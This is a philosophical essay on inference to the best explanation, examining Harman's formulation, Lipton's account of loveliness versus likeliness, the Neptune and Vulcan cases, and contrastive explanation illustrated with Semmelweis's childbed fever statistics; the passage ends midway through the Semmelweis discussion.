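# Inference to the Best Explanation as a Matter of Judgement: Lipton and Williamson

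## What inference to the best explanation is, and what it would take for it to be a rule

Inference to the best explanation (IBE), which many philosophers also call abduction, is reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that would best explain it. Doctors reason this way when they infer a disease from symptoms. Charles Darwin defended natural selection this way, arguing that a false theory could hardly explain so many classes of facts so well. Most philosophers agree that people use IBE constantly, both in science and outside it, but they disagree about its exact form and whether anyone ought to trust it.

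Many defenders of inference to the best explanation also hold that it is a matter of judgement. They say that explanations are better or worse by degrees, that a good explanation may no longer seem good once we learn more, and that nobody can write down a formula for picking the best one. Peter Lipton, who wrote the standard book on the subject, and Timothy Williamson, who recommends the method for philosophy as well as for science, both hold views of this kind. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what such a formula would have to do.

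The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) illustrates inference to the best explanation with a simple example. You know that Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship. Someone tells you she has just seen them jogging together. You conclude that they have made up. Nothing you know entails this, and you have no statistics about such cases. You conclude it because a reconciliation would explain the jogging better than anything else you can think of.

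Inference to the best explanation (IBE) is ampliative, meaning that its conclusion goes beyond what its premises logically contain. True premises therefore don't guarantee a true conclusion, as they do in deduction. Induction from frequencies is also ampliative, but only IBE appeals to explanation. You use induction when you learn that 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French and that Louise is a Flemish college student, and infer that she speaks both. The border between induction and IBE is not sharp. If you have seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour, you may infer that all elephants are grey, on the grounds that this would best explain what you have seen. That is an inference to the best explanation that uses statistics.

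Charles Sanders Peirce, the American pragmatist who gave philosophy the word "abduction", used it mainly for coming up with a hypothesis. On his account, when we find a surprising fact C that would be a matter of course if A were true, we have reason to suspect A. Dellsén points out in *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (2024) that we cannot use this inference to choose between rival theories, since Lavoisier's oxygen theory and the older phlogiston theory both make it a matter of course that a flame dies in a vacuum.

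### Harman's statement and its successors

The phrase "inference to the best explanation" comes from the title of a paper in *The Philosophical Review* by the American philosopher Gilbert Harman (1965). He mainly wanted to show that sound generalisation from observed cases is a special case of explanatory inference. In such an inference, several hypotheses might explain the evidence, so one has to be able to reject the alternatives. One therefore starts from the premise that a given hypothesis would explain the evidence "better" (his quotation marks) than any rival would, and concludes that it is true. Harman suggested that judging which hypothesis is better would involve considerations such as which is simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc (less obviously patched up to fit), and which explains more. He granted that the exact nature of these considerations was a problem, but said he would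 not discuss it further.

It was fair in a short paper about something else, but the gap has proved hard to fill. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a book chapter on the paper's influence, points out that definitions of simplicity, plausibility and the rest are missing, and so are their weights, which might vary with the context or the scientist.

Later writers have tried to turn Harman's description into something closer to a rule. In the textbook version, we start with evidence E and candidate explanations H₁, …, Hₙ, and infer that the candidate that best explains E is true. What this rule amounts to depends mostly on the terms "explains" and "best", and neither has an agreed definition. Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, counts more than half a dozen philosophical models of explanation. On some of them, explaining an event means deducing it from a law; on others,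 it means giving its causes, or bringing it under the same few principles as other things. Wesley Salmon concluded that until somebody settles the matter, IBE has "no clear meaning". "Best" lacks an agreed definition for the reasons Harman gave.

Before looking for the best explanation of a fact, we have to decide whether the fact calls for one, and the textbook version doesn't address how. Evelyn Adams won the New Jersey Lottery in 1985 and again in 1986. Some people want to know why, and others put it down to coincidence. Improbability alone can't be the test, because any particular person's win is improbable and somebody has to win. Cabrera thinks knowing when to ask for an explanation may be a practical skill that people learn by trial and error.

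Even if all its terms were clear, the textbook version would have a flaw. Its premise is only that a hypothesis is a better explanation than the other candidates on the list, but its conclusion is that the hypothesis is true. If the list is a "bad lot", meaning that none of the candidates is true, then the best of them is false.

One repair, which Alan Musgrave and Lipton both proposed, is to add a threshold, so that we infer the best candidate only if it is a good enough explanation. In his encyclopaedia article *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) justifies the threshold by noting that scientists sometimes accept none of the available hypotheses, which the textbook version does not allow for. Scientists also sometimes accept two compatible explanations of the same thing, so the choice has to be among competing explanations only.

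The repair adds two more undefined terms, "sufficiently good" and "competing". Lipton asks how good "sufficiently good" is but leaves the question open. Harman argued in *Competition for Evidential Support* that hypotheses can compete for the support of the same evidence without contradicting each other, and that the principles for telling when they compete are obscure. Some philosophers would also require the best hypothesis to be much better than the second best. That threshold is separate from Lipton's, since a hypothesis can be much better than its rivals and still be poor.

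Theo Kuipers instead weakened the conclusion. In his version, if one candidate explains E better than the others do, you may infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are. Because this conclusion only compares the candidates, it can be true even if all of them are false, so the bad lot does no harm. But the rule now depends on closeness to the truth, of which philosophers have many accounts and no agreement, and it leaves "better" as undefined as it was in 1965. Someone who wants to know what to believe about Tim and Harry may also be dissatisfied to learn only that reconciliation is nearer the truth than the other explanations that came to mind.

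### Graded, defeasible, non-algorithmic

Defenders of IBE as judgement usually conflate three claims. One is that IBE is graded. An explanation can be better or worse, it can warrant more or less confidence, and the threshold for "good enough" may be higher for one person than for another.

Another claim is that IBE is defeasible, meaning that new information can undo the inference without showing any premise to be false. Suppose you learn that Tim and Harry are former business partners who still have money to settle. They had the row, and your informant saw them jogging, but they may have been talking business, so reconciliation no longer stands out as the best explanation. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, a selection from his book *Thought*, Harman (1973) built this into the inference, so that one also concludes that no undermining evidence exists.

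The remaining claim is that IBE is non-algorithmic, an algorithm being a stated procedure that fixes the answer from the inputs and leaves nothing to the user's judgement. It is tempting to think that this follows from the other two. If everything is a matter of degree and every verdict is provisional, what room is there for a procedure? Quite a lot, as it turns out, and the standard way of revising probabilities is the proof. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

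$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | ¬H) is its probability if the hypothesis is false. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior.

Put some invented numbers on Tim and Harry. Before the sighting you think there is a 20 per cent chance that they have made up. If they have, the chance of someone seeing them jog together this week is 12 per cent; if they haven't, it is 1 per cent. Then

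$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.12 \times 0.20}{0.12 \times 0.20 + 0.01 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.024}{0.032} = 0.75.$$

Suppose the news about the business partnership leaves the prior and the 12 per cent unchanged but makes a joint jog between enemies less strange, raising the 1 per cent to 6. The denominator becomes 0.024 + 0.048 = 0.072, and the posterior drops to one third. The odds have gone from three to one in favour of reconciliation to two to one against, though no premise turned out to be false. The reasoning is graded and defeasible, and it can be done on a pocket calculator.

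As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, probability theory derives new probabilities only from ones you already have. A defender of judgement can fairly reply that you used judgement when you settled on 12 per cent and 1 per cent. That may be true, but it is a claim about where the inputs come from, and it needs a separate argument because it does not follow merely from the facts that confidence comes in degrees and that conclusions can be overturned.

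### Three things "non-algorithmic" can mean

People who deny that IBE is algorithmic may mean that it is not valid by logical form. A valid deduction stays valid when you change its subject matter, but other inferences can become unreasonable. "Some men are mortal, so all men are mortal" looks reasonable, and "some men are Greeks, so all men are Greeks" does not, though the two have the same form. The philosopher of science John Norton gives this pair of examples to argue that form alone cannot justify an induction. IBE is certainly non-algorithmic in this sense, and nobody in the debate disputes it, but the same is true of every ampliative inference, including the one about Louise.

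They may mean instead that nobody can state a rule which takes the evidence and the candidate hypotheses and returns the right verdict. Those who defend judgement and those who want a measure disagree mainly about this claim. Norton (2021), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter of his book *The Material Theory of Induction*, accepts it as a critic of IBE. He argues that even if you know a hypothesis gives the best explanation of the evidence, you cannot say whether to infer it without further details, so IBE is not a self-contained rule. He also thinks that each attempt to define a term in IBE brings in several new terms that need defining, and the successive versions above support him on this point at least.

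Cabrera reports that Lipton answers this sort of complaint with an analogy to language. People use a grammar to understand sentences without being able to describe its structure adequately, and they may use explanatory considerations in the same way. *Inferring and Explaining* illustrates the point with Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". English speakers can tell at once that it is grammatical but meaningless, though hardly any of them could write out the rules they relied on. The analogy answers the worry that people can't be using a method they can't state, but it gives less support to the claim that no rule exists. Chomsky himself thinks speakers have internalised a grammar, which they may never be able to bring to mind. If explanatory judgement is like that, it also relies on a rule.

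Finally, "non-algorithmic" can mean that no computable process could produce the verdicts, which is a far stronger claim. Some well-defined problems are like this. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. But vague virtues and missing weights are no evidence that explanatory judgement is such a problem. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes at length, proposes that when you see sandal prints on an empty beach and think at once of a walker, your mind has run an unconscious "algorithm" that scans a huge store of remembered scenarios and keeps only those that are minimally plausible. The chapter objects, with reason, that he offers no evidence for this. Someone who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have ruled it out as the cause of the prints,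 even unconsciously. Still, Schurz's account is coherent, and that is enough to show that the two claims are different, since a judgement that nobody can put into a rule may come from a process that a machine could carry out.

The judgement could be justified even if we couldn't state a rule for making it. Davey argues that the evidence we have can by itself justify belief in an explanation, without a general principle of non-deductive reasoning to support it.

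### Neptune and Vulcan

Nineteenth-century astronomers twice drew what looks like the same inference. Early in the century, they found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted, assuming the solar system had no undiscovered planets. Newton's theory might have been false, but that seemed a poor explanation after the theory's long run of successes. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently inferred that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. Leverrier persuaded an astronomer at the Berlin Observatory to look, and in 1846 the astronomer found Neptune within one degree of where Leverrier had predicted, according to the science site Fourmilab.

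Leverrier then studied the rest of the solar system. By 1859, as Whitmore recounts in *The Mercury Puzzle* (2026), he had found that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, was advancing faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. The unexplained part was roughly 40 seconds of arc a century, or about a ninetieth of a degree. Leverrier again inferred an unseen planet, this time close to the Sun. *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet*, in Nautilus, calls the chain of reasoning "impeccable". The planet was soon named Vulcan, but no one ever found it.

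In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, a draft of his companion chapter on examples, Norton (2016) describes what happened to the rival explanations. By 1915 astronomers had also tried a flattened Sun, a cloud of matter around the Sun, and a change to Newton's law. Asaph Hall suggested that gravity falls off very slightly faster than the square of the distance, with an exponent of about 2.00000016. This accounted for Mercury's motion but made the predictions for the Moon wrong. The other proposals also conflicted with other evidence. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity predicted the missing motion without any number he could adjust to fit it.

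The Neptune and Vulcan inferences have the same outline. In each, a well-tested law and a list of known bodies predict a planet's orbit, the planet departs from it, an extra body would explain the departure, and the law has too good a record to give up lightly. If anything, the case for Vulcan started out stronger, because the discovery of Neptune had just shown that the method worked. A rule could still govern both inferences even though one succeeded and the other failed, because an explicit rule can sometimes mislead, as the 96 per cent rule will about some Flemish student. Vulcan's failure is evidence that IBE is fallible, which its defenders never denied.

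The Uranus and Mercury cases are more awkward for the particular rules that have been proposed. The textbook version licenses belief in Vulcan if Vulcan was the best candidate in 1859. So does the version with a threshold, unless someone can say why a hidden planet was a good enough explanation for Uranus but not for Mercury. Kuipers's version concerns whether "hidden planet, Newton right" was closer to the truth than "no hidden planet, Newton slightly wrong". Hall's formula failed, but we now know that his hypothesis was right to place the fault in Newton's theory. Whether that makes it closer to the truth overall depends on which account of closeness you pick.

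A more specific consideration counted against Vulcan. Simon Newcomb, whose 1895 study of the inner planets became the authority, dismissed the idea because a planet massive enough to explain Mercury's motion could not have gone undiscovered for so long. His argument depends on knowing what astronomers were able to see, and such knowledge appears nowhere in Harman's list of considerations or in any of the later versions. One can imagine a much longer rule that takes facts like this as inputs and weighs them against the record of Newton's theory, but nobody has written one. *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy*, in Science News, quotes the cosmologist Ofer Lahav and the philosopher Michela Massimi, who think that when observations conflict with a theory it is "never clear" whether scientists should revise the theory or the assumptions around it, such as the number of planets.

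## Lipton's account: the explanation that would give most understanding

Newcomb dismissed Vulcan because he already knew how large a planet astronomers could have missed. Background knowledge like this plays a large part in the account Peter Lipton gave in *Inference to the Best Explanation*. Lipton was an American philosopher of science who taught at Cambridge from 1991 until his death in 2007. According to the obituary *In Memoriam* (2022), the book grew out of his Oxford dissertation. He published it in 1991 and revised it substantially for a second edition in 2004.

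Lipton held that IBE is at most "an illuminating chapter" in the story of how we infer. Walker (2008) quotes the remark in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Science*, a doctoral thesis that works closely through Lipton's book.

### From evidence to conclusion

Lipton starts by separating potential explanations, which would explain the evidence if they were true, from actual explanations, which are true and do explain it. On his account, we infer that the best potential explanation is an actual one. He says "an" because a fact can have several true explanations. We can't follow the instruction "infer the best actual explanation", because we would first have to know which explanations are true.

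On Lipton's account, we first use background beliefs to narrow the possible hypotheses to a short list. We then compare these by how well each would explain the evidence, and infer the best one if it is good enough. Otherwise we infer nothing.

Walker gives an example from his own life. Soon after he moved to Bristol, he began to notice many police cars, sirens and officers. He considered coincidence, a high crime rate, an unusually quick police force, a fashion for hoax calls, and a police station near his house. He also wondered whether a recent mugging had made him more alert to the police. He ruled these out one by one using crime statistics, a map and the large number of sightings. He concluded that he lived near a high-crime neighbourhood and that his usual walks followed the main roads that the police used to answer calls. At the time he never considered that he might be having a hallucination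 lasting several weeks, or that the police were trying to impress him, though either would have explained the sirens.

Lipton thinks that everyone works from a short list in this way. Nobody could write down every hypothesis that would explain some sirens, and as Walker says, anyone who tried would never get to the point of choosing one. We use our background beliefs to make the short list. Since we reached those beliefs by earlier inferences to the best explanation, Lipton holds that explanatory considerations help us make the list as well as choose from it. He compares this with evolution. Half a wing is no use for flying, but it might have survived because it helped an animal swim or crawl, and a wing could later develop from it. The explanations we have already accepted limit which hypotheses we think of, much as an animal's existing structures limit which organs can evolve next.

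Because we choose from a short list, we keep more of our old beliefs than we would if we considered every possible explanation. Lipton's account fits this conservatism, but it makes scientific revolutions harder to understand, as Walker notes. For example, no astronomer in 1859 had curved spacetime on his short list of explanations for Mercury's orbit.

It isn't clear that we always compare explanations. *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a book chapter on his account, describes an exchange in which the philosopher Frederick Suppe objected that scientific papers don't have the structure of IBE. Lipton replied that scientists can argue for a hypothesis by showing how much it would explain, without considering any alternative, and that different scientists may argue for different hypotheses in different papers. If he is right, the comparison often takes place across a scientific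 community and over years. A scientist who has only one hypothesis can judge only whether it meets the threshold.

### Why "best" cannot mean "likeliest"

Lipton's encyclopaedia article *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000) argues that the best explanation should not be defined as the most probable one, or in his word the "likeliest". He grants that scientists infer only what they judge likeliest, but thinks this definition would make the model nearly trivial. We want a model of inference to learn how people judge that one hypothesis is more probable than another. Saying that they infer the likeliest explanation is, for Lipton, much like saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals, which may be true but doesn't teach anyone how to cook.

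Lipton therefore takes "best" to mean "loveliest", the explanation that would, if true, give the most understanding. On this reading, the model is that people judge how probable an explanation is by how much they would understand if it were true, which could turn out to be false. In a shorter encyclopaedia entry, also called *Inference to the Best Explanation*, he says that an account of inference should give the "symptoms of likeliness", and he proposes loveliness as the symptom.

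Suppose you ask why smoking opium puts people to sleep, and someone answers that opium has a "dormative power". The answer is almost certainly right, since a dormative power is just a power to put people to sleep, but you understand hardly any more than before. Lipton uses this as his example of an explanation that is likely but unlovely. He adds that it doesn't threaten his model, because the model concerns competing explanations. A scientist can accept both this explanation and an account of what opium does to the nervous system, since the two don't compete.

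Lipton's example of an explanation that is lovely but unlikely is a conspiracy theory. A good one traces many apparently unconnected events to a single hidden plan, so we would understand a great deal if it were true. Walker is not convinced by either example. He finds a little loveliness in the dormative power, since it improves on restating the evidence, and he points out that conspiracy theories often look lovely only until you ask about the evidence that the theorist has ignored. That is fair, but the distinction doesn't depend on conspiracy theories. Newton's theory of gravitation would, if true, explain the tides, falling apples and the orbits of the planets by one law. Physicists no longer think it is strictly true, but that doesn't reduce the understanding it would give if it were.

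The sirens are a neater example. Walker could have explained them by saying only that he spent a lot of time near main roads. His actual conclusion entails this, and if A entails B, then P(B) ≥ P(A), so the less detailed hypothesis is at least as probable. But he would have understood less if he had stopped there, so adding detail can make a hypothesis lovelier even though it can never make it more probable.

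Walker notes that Lipton's slogan that loveliness is a guide to likeliness is ambiguous. It can mean that people use loveliness to judge how probable an explanation is, or that lovelier explanations are more often true. People might well judge by loveliness and judge badly, so showing that they judge this way does not show that they are right to do so.

### Degrees of loveliness

Each virtue Lipton lists comes in degrees. One explanation can cover more types of phenomena than another, cover them more precisely, or give more information about the mechanism. It can also bring together more phenomena that had seemed unrelated, or do more to simplify our picture of the world. Lipton does not say how much of one virtue would make up for having less of another.

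Without a way to weigh the virtues against each other, they give only a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose that hypothesis A explains five kinds of phenomena roughly, B explains three of the five very precisely, and C explains the same three roughly. If they are otherwise alike, A is lovelier than C because it has more scope, and B is lovelier than C because it is more precise. But A has more scope than B, and B is more precise than A, so neither is lovelier than the other. Nor are they tied, because then any small improvement to A would make it lovelier than B. If A explained a sixth kind of phenomenon, B would still be more precise, so the two would remain unranked.

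A partial ordering is enough when one hypothesis on the short list is at least as good as every rival in all respects and better in some. In other cases there may be no "loveliest explanation". Scientists sometimes choose between a broad theory and a precise one, and Lipton needs more than the partial ordering if his model is to cover those choices. Even a complete ordering cannot supply the threshold.

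Lipton's remarks about background beliefs suggest how we might get a fuller ranking of explanations than the bare virtues provide. He holds that the loveliness of an explanation depends partly on which other explanations we already accept, and that the standard varies between scientific traditions. He thinks unification and mechanism are virtues in very many traditions, but that there may be some in which they don't figure at all. Members of a tradition who care more about scope than precision could therefore rank A above B. This would give them a fuller ranking, but people in another tradition might reverse it, and it might not cover every pair.

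### Identification, matching and guiding

Lipton sets himself three tasks. One of them, identification, is to say which features make an explanation lovely. He adds fruitfulness and fit with background beliefs to the virtues above, and develops an account of how a contrast (why this rather than that?) picks out the causes worth citing. He admits that nobody has an uncontroversial analysis of unification or simplicity. *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation* criticizes him for rehearsing familiar virtues without investigating how they apply to the interpretation of an experimental result. Walker, a defender, similarly complains that Lipton keeps acknowledging the need to say something substantial about loveliness but keeps putting it off.

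Matching means showing that people generally judge the explanations they find lovelier to be likelier, though the overlap doesn't have to be perfect. Lipton thinks the prospects are good. People tend to think a hypothesis better supported if it explains many observed phenomena accurately, and he believes the same goes for hypotheses that specify a mechanism, unify, or are simple. *Inference to the Best Explanation, 2nd Edition*, a review of the book, objects that this tendency is not at all obvious and seems to require an argument.

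Guiding is the hardest task. Lipton has to show that people judge an explanation likely *because* they find it lovely. A match between the explanations they find lovely and those they judge likely can't show that by itself, just as people who carry umbrellas tend to wear raincoats, but not because of the umbrellas.

A critic can accept the match and say that something other than loveliness guides us. One candidate is John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which we compare a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and attribute the effect to whatever differs between them. Mill's method makes no explicit appeal to explanation. Another candidate is probability. Suppose that a hypothesis H entails a prediction E, so that P(E | H) = 1. Bayes' theorem then reduces to

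$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

The less probable the prediction was beforehand, the more its success raises the probability of H. Suppose H starts with a probability of 5 per cent. If H entails a vague prediction that had a 50 per cent chance of coming true, success raises the probability of H to 10 per cent. If H entails a precise prediction that had only a 10 per cent chance, success raises it to 50 per cent. Precise hypotheses therefore gain more when they succeed, and the calculation doesn't depend on how much understanding they would give.

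Success at matching makes guiding harder to prove. To establish the match, Lipton has to show that lovely explanations are the ones that make precise predictions, identify the difference between cases, and so on. But his rivals say that these features are what guide our judgements. We can tell whether people respond to loveliness or to the rivals' features only in cases where an explanation has one without the other, and the closer the match, the fewer such cases there are. Lipton calls this a "delicate position" for a defender of IBE.

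Lipton has two replies. One is that the rival accounts have serious faults too. Enumerative induction, which extends an observed pattern to new cases, can take us from red-shifted light in one star to red-shifted light in another, but not to the conclusion that the star is receding, because the recession was never part of the observed pattern. The hypothetico-deductive model says that a successful prediction supports any hypothesis that entails it, which makes support far too easy to come by. Let H be the hypothesis that all ravens are black, and P the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow. H entails "H or P", and the sunrise makes "H or P" true, so on this model the sunrise supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Lipton says that if IBE describes more inferences better than any other available account does, we have a powerful reason to suppose that loveliness guides us.

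This argument is itself an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as good as its list of rivals. A critic could combine Mill's method for experiments with probability for precise predictions, and would then not have to defend either of the accounts that Lipton has just criticised. Lipton also argues against Mill, as Timothy Lyons reports in a review of the second edition of *Inference to the Best Explanation*, that IBE describes how we select among unobserved and unobservable causes, which Mill's method does not. This is an advantage over Mill but not over probability theory, which applies to hypotheses about unobservable things as readily as to any others. Lipton reconciles IBE with probability theory by suggesting that people use explanatory considerations to arrive at their probabilities.

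His other reply is that the match needs explaining. It would be a strange coincidence if the hypotheses scientists judge likeliest just happened to be the ones that would give most understanding. Darwin explained why organisms suit their environments by saying that unsuited ones tend not to survive. Similarly, if scientists select hypotheses for their explanatory virtues, we should expect the hypotheses they judge likely to be lovely. Lipton concludes that he has met the challenge unless opponents can explain the match better.

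The comparison with Darwin also helps the critic, because natural selection can preserve a trait without favouring it. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with a toy that sorts balls by size. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy doesn't sort by colour. Similarly, scientists who selected hypotheses purely for precise and successful predictions would end up with lovely hypotheses, so long as precise hypotheses are generally lovely. Lipton's reply makes it hard to believe that the match is an accident, but it gives little reason to prefer his explanation of the match to the critic's. In *Inference to the Only Explanation*, Woodward (2024) goes further, arguing that finding explanations is a goal of science in its own right and that, with one exception, the role of explanatory quality is not to guide us to hypotheses that are true or well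 supported.

### Barnes: two judgements from one source

The philosopher Eric Barnes had offered a rival explanation of the match in his 1995 paper "Inference to the Loveliest Explanation". He argued that our judgements of loveliness and likeliness agree because both come from a general picture of how causes work in the world.

One of Barnes's examples, as Walker sets it out, concerns a man named Harry who hits a dog called Fido rather than another called Bozo. Perhaps Fido had bitten him and Bozo had not, or perhaps Fido reminded him of a childhood pet and Bozo did not. The bite is the lovelier explanation because we know how a bite leads to a blow: people lash out at whatever hurts them. It is also the likelier one, as Lipton would expect. Barnes then gives the childhood hypothesis a mechanism too, in which Harry's childhood dog made friends with his worst enemy, Harry suppressed his hatred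 for years, and he lost control when he saw Fido. Barnes claims that this hypothesis would now give as much understanding as the bite, but that we still think it less likely. We have plenty of independent evidence that bites lead to blows, and none that a pet's disloyalty does. Barnes thinks this evidence guided our judgement all along.

Barnes treats unification in the same way. In the seventeenth century some people treated sword wounds by rubbing a "sympathetic powder" on the sword. Their patients did recover faster, apparently because the usual treatments did more harm than leaving a wound alone. The powder hypothesis is unlovely, since it replaces one unexplained fact with another. But according to Barnes, we think it unlikely because a great deal of evidence counts against causes that heal wounds at a distance, not because it is unlovely.

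Walker answers that the loveliness of an explanation depends on our background beliefs, which already include what we know about dogs, bites and old grudges. Given those beliefs, the childhood story has a less familiar mechanism and so gives less understanding. Loveliness and likeliness then agree again. But if a mechanism is lovely because we have often seen it at work, our knowledge of how often it works may be all that guides us. Lipton himself wanted an account of loveliness that is conceptually independent of likeliness. Walker recognises this problem and replies that we can still say what a familiar mechanism is, or what kind of unification we want, without talking about probability. That may keep the two concepts apart, but Barnes needs only to show that the evidence alone can explain our judgement, and in Harry's case it seems to.

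Harry may not be typical, though. Everyone has experience of bites and blows, but scientists who propose a new kind of unobserved cause often have no comparable experience. They may well rely more on how much the hypothesis would explain. Barnes can say, as he does about the powder, that general knowledge still rules out some hypotheses. But several may remain, and his examples don't show how people choose among them.

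Barnes also argued that loveliness is a poor measure of understanding. He thinks that understanding an event means knowing its causes. If the world's causes were fragmented, a fragmented theory would give us the most understanding, and we prize unified theories only because we assume that the world is unified. Lipton replied in the second edition that understanding also depends on how we describe the causes. He accepted that we would understand a chaotic, disunified world less well than a simple, unified one: "Some possible worlds make more sense than others." This seems right. Even if a list of unconnected causes were all there was to know about such a chaotic world, someone who knew the whole list could still find that world baffling.

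### How far Lipton denies that there is a rule

Lipton says less against rules than one might expect. In the introduction to the book, he adds riding a bicycle to the comparison with grammar, as another example of something people do better than they can describe, but he does not conclude that there is nothing to describe. *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes him asking how well his model describes part of what goes on in the "cognitive black box" behind our inferences. The chapter also notes that he applies his model at different times to human psychology, to the interpretation of experiments and to the choice between theories. As with grammar, a mechanism in the head might follow a rule that no scientist could state.

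Lipton also separates describing our inferences, which means saying what principles we use, from justifying them, which means showing that those principles are good. *In Memoriam* notes that much of the book is devoted to description, and that he did not claim to have a watertight argument that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. A description can be correct without containing a formula. For example, "People favour explanations that would give them more understanding" might be true and worth knowing, although nobody could use it to calculate which theory a given scientist will accept. *Against IBE*, a critical chapter, finds that recent defenders in general are similarly modest and no longer claim that IBE is a formal scheme on a par with deduction.

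In the first chapter of *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton comes close to saying that there must be rules. He imagines that we know a person's evidence and some of the rules she follows, and that these leave open what she will conclude. If we have described all her evidence and she isn't behaving erratically, he says, this shows that there are "hidden rules", which we can try to discover by studying her inferences. His example is Chomsky's argument about language. Children hear a limited and often ungrammatical sample of speech, which is compatible with many possible languages, yet they learn the one spoken around them. Chomsky concludes that they are born with principles that exclude most of the others.

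Lipton's next example, from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, is harder to explain by rules. Scientists in a mature field largely agree about which problems to work on and what counts as solving them, but the theories, data and methods they can state are not enough to settle these questions. Kuhn attributes the agreement to exemplars, the concrete problem solutions that scientists learn in training. Scientists pick new problems that look like an exemplar, try techniques like those that worked before, and judge the results against it. In Lipton's summary, rules neither create nor govern these similarities, but the resulting research "mimics" research that follows rules. Later in the book, he suggests that exemplars may also help determine what a field counts as a lovely explanation.

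These remarks about exemplars are the best evidence for reading Lipton as an opponent of rules, but they support that reading only weakly. In the first chapter he is setting out Kuhn's view of the specialised judgements that scientists make within a field. He then groups Chomsky's rules and Kuhn's exemplars as "unacknowledged principles of induction". He adds that it is natural to suppose there are general principles as well, and that insofar as our inductive practices are systematic, we must be using principles beyond those of deduction.

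## How a contrast makes one explanation better than another: the childbed fever case

Lipton never said precisely what makes an explanation simple or unifying, but he was much more exact about contrasts. People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened rather than something else. Lipton calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". He argues that whether a cause explains the fact depends on the foil.

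### Why this rather than that

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton uses a famine in India as an example. A peasant blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. They can both be right. The peasant wants to know why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, when reserves were just as low but there was no drought. The official wants to know why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries that had the same drought.

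Under Lipton's Difference Condition, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q didn't happen. His encyclopaedia article *Inference to the Best Explanation* illustrates this with paresis, a partial paralysis that untreated syphilis can cause. Suppose Smith has paresis, but Jones and Doe don't. Smith and Doe had untreated syphilis, while Jones never had syphilis. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, but not why he rather than Doe has it, because Doe's syphilis is a counterpart of Smith's.

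The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a different rule, that we should cite a cause of P that would not have caused Q if Q had happened. Lipton objects that this is too easy to satisfy. Smith's syphilis would not have caused paresis in Doe, so it satisfies Lewis's rule, but it plainly doesn't explain why Smith rather than Doe has paresis. The Difference Condition avoids this mistake because it concerns what actually happened to Doe.

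Lipton's condition has trouble with another of his own examples. When a thermometer warms up, the rise in temperature explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. There is only one thermometer, so there is no second case in which to look for a missing counterpart. Lipton admits that his condition works smoothly only when we can compare two actual cases, such as two patients. He suggests that for a single case we might ask how the past would have differed if the fact had not occurred, but he doesn't develop the idea.

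Lipton also explains why people use foils. Suppose your car is belching black smoke. A full list of the causes would include many that the engine needs to run, and removing one of those might leave you with a car that doesn't move. If you ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally, the answer is more likely to tell you what to repair.

Unlike scope and precision, the Difference Condition doesn't come in degrees. If a cause has a counterpart in the other case, it doesn't explain the contrast at all. The condition therefore looks more like a rule than anything else in Lipton's account. He also thinks the condition helps with inference, because a contrast in the evidence can show which hypotheses are worth taking seriously. His main example is the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in Vienna in the 1840s.

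### The two maternity clinics

From late 1840, the General Hospital in Vienna trained medical students in one of its two maternity clinics and midwives in the other. Childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, killed many patients in both, but far more in the students' clinic. Semmelweis became an assistant there in 1846. He later published the figures in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861).

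| Period | Students' clinic | Midwives' clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 1,989 deaths in 20,042 births (9.9%) | 691 deaths in 17,791 births (3.9%) |
| 1846 alone | 459 in 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 in 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1848, with chlorine washing in the students' clinic | 45 in 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 in 3,219 (1.3%) |

Semmelweis's table gives an average of 3.38 per cent for the midwives' clinic in 1841–46, but this seems to be a slip, since his totals work out to 3.88 per cent.

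In *Eliminative Abduction*, Bird lists the main hypotheses that Semmelweis considered at first. The cause might be the weather or some other "epidemic influence", crowding, or rough examinations by the students. A priest walked through the students' clinic on his way to dying women, and might be frightening the others. Birth position might also matter, since women in that clinic gave birth on their backs, while those in the midwives' clinic lay on their sides.

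The weather was the same for both clinics. The midwives' clinic was, if anything, more crowded, because women who had heard about the death rates tried to get into it. Weather and crowding might still have been among the causes of childbed fever, just as syphilis is a cause of Smith's paresis. But both were also present in the midwives' clinic, so they couldn't explain why more women died in the students' clinic. The students may have been a little rougher than the midwives, but Semmelweis thought the difference was tiny compared with the injuries of childbirth.

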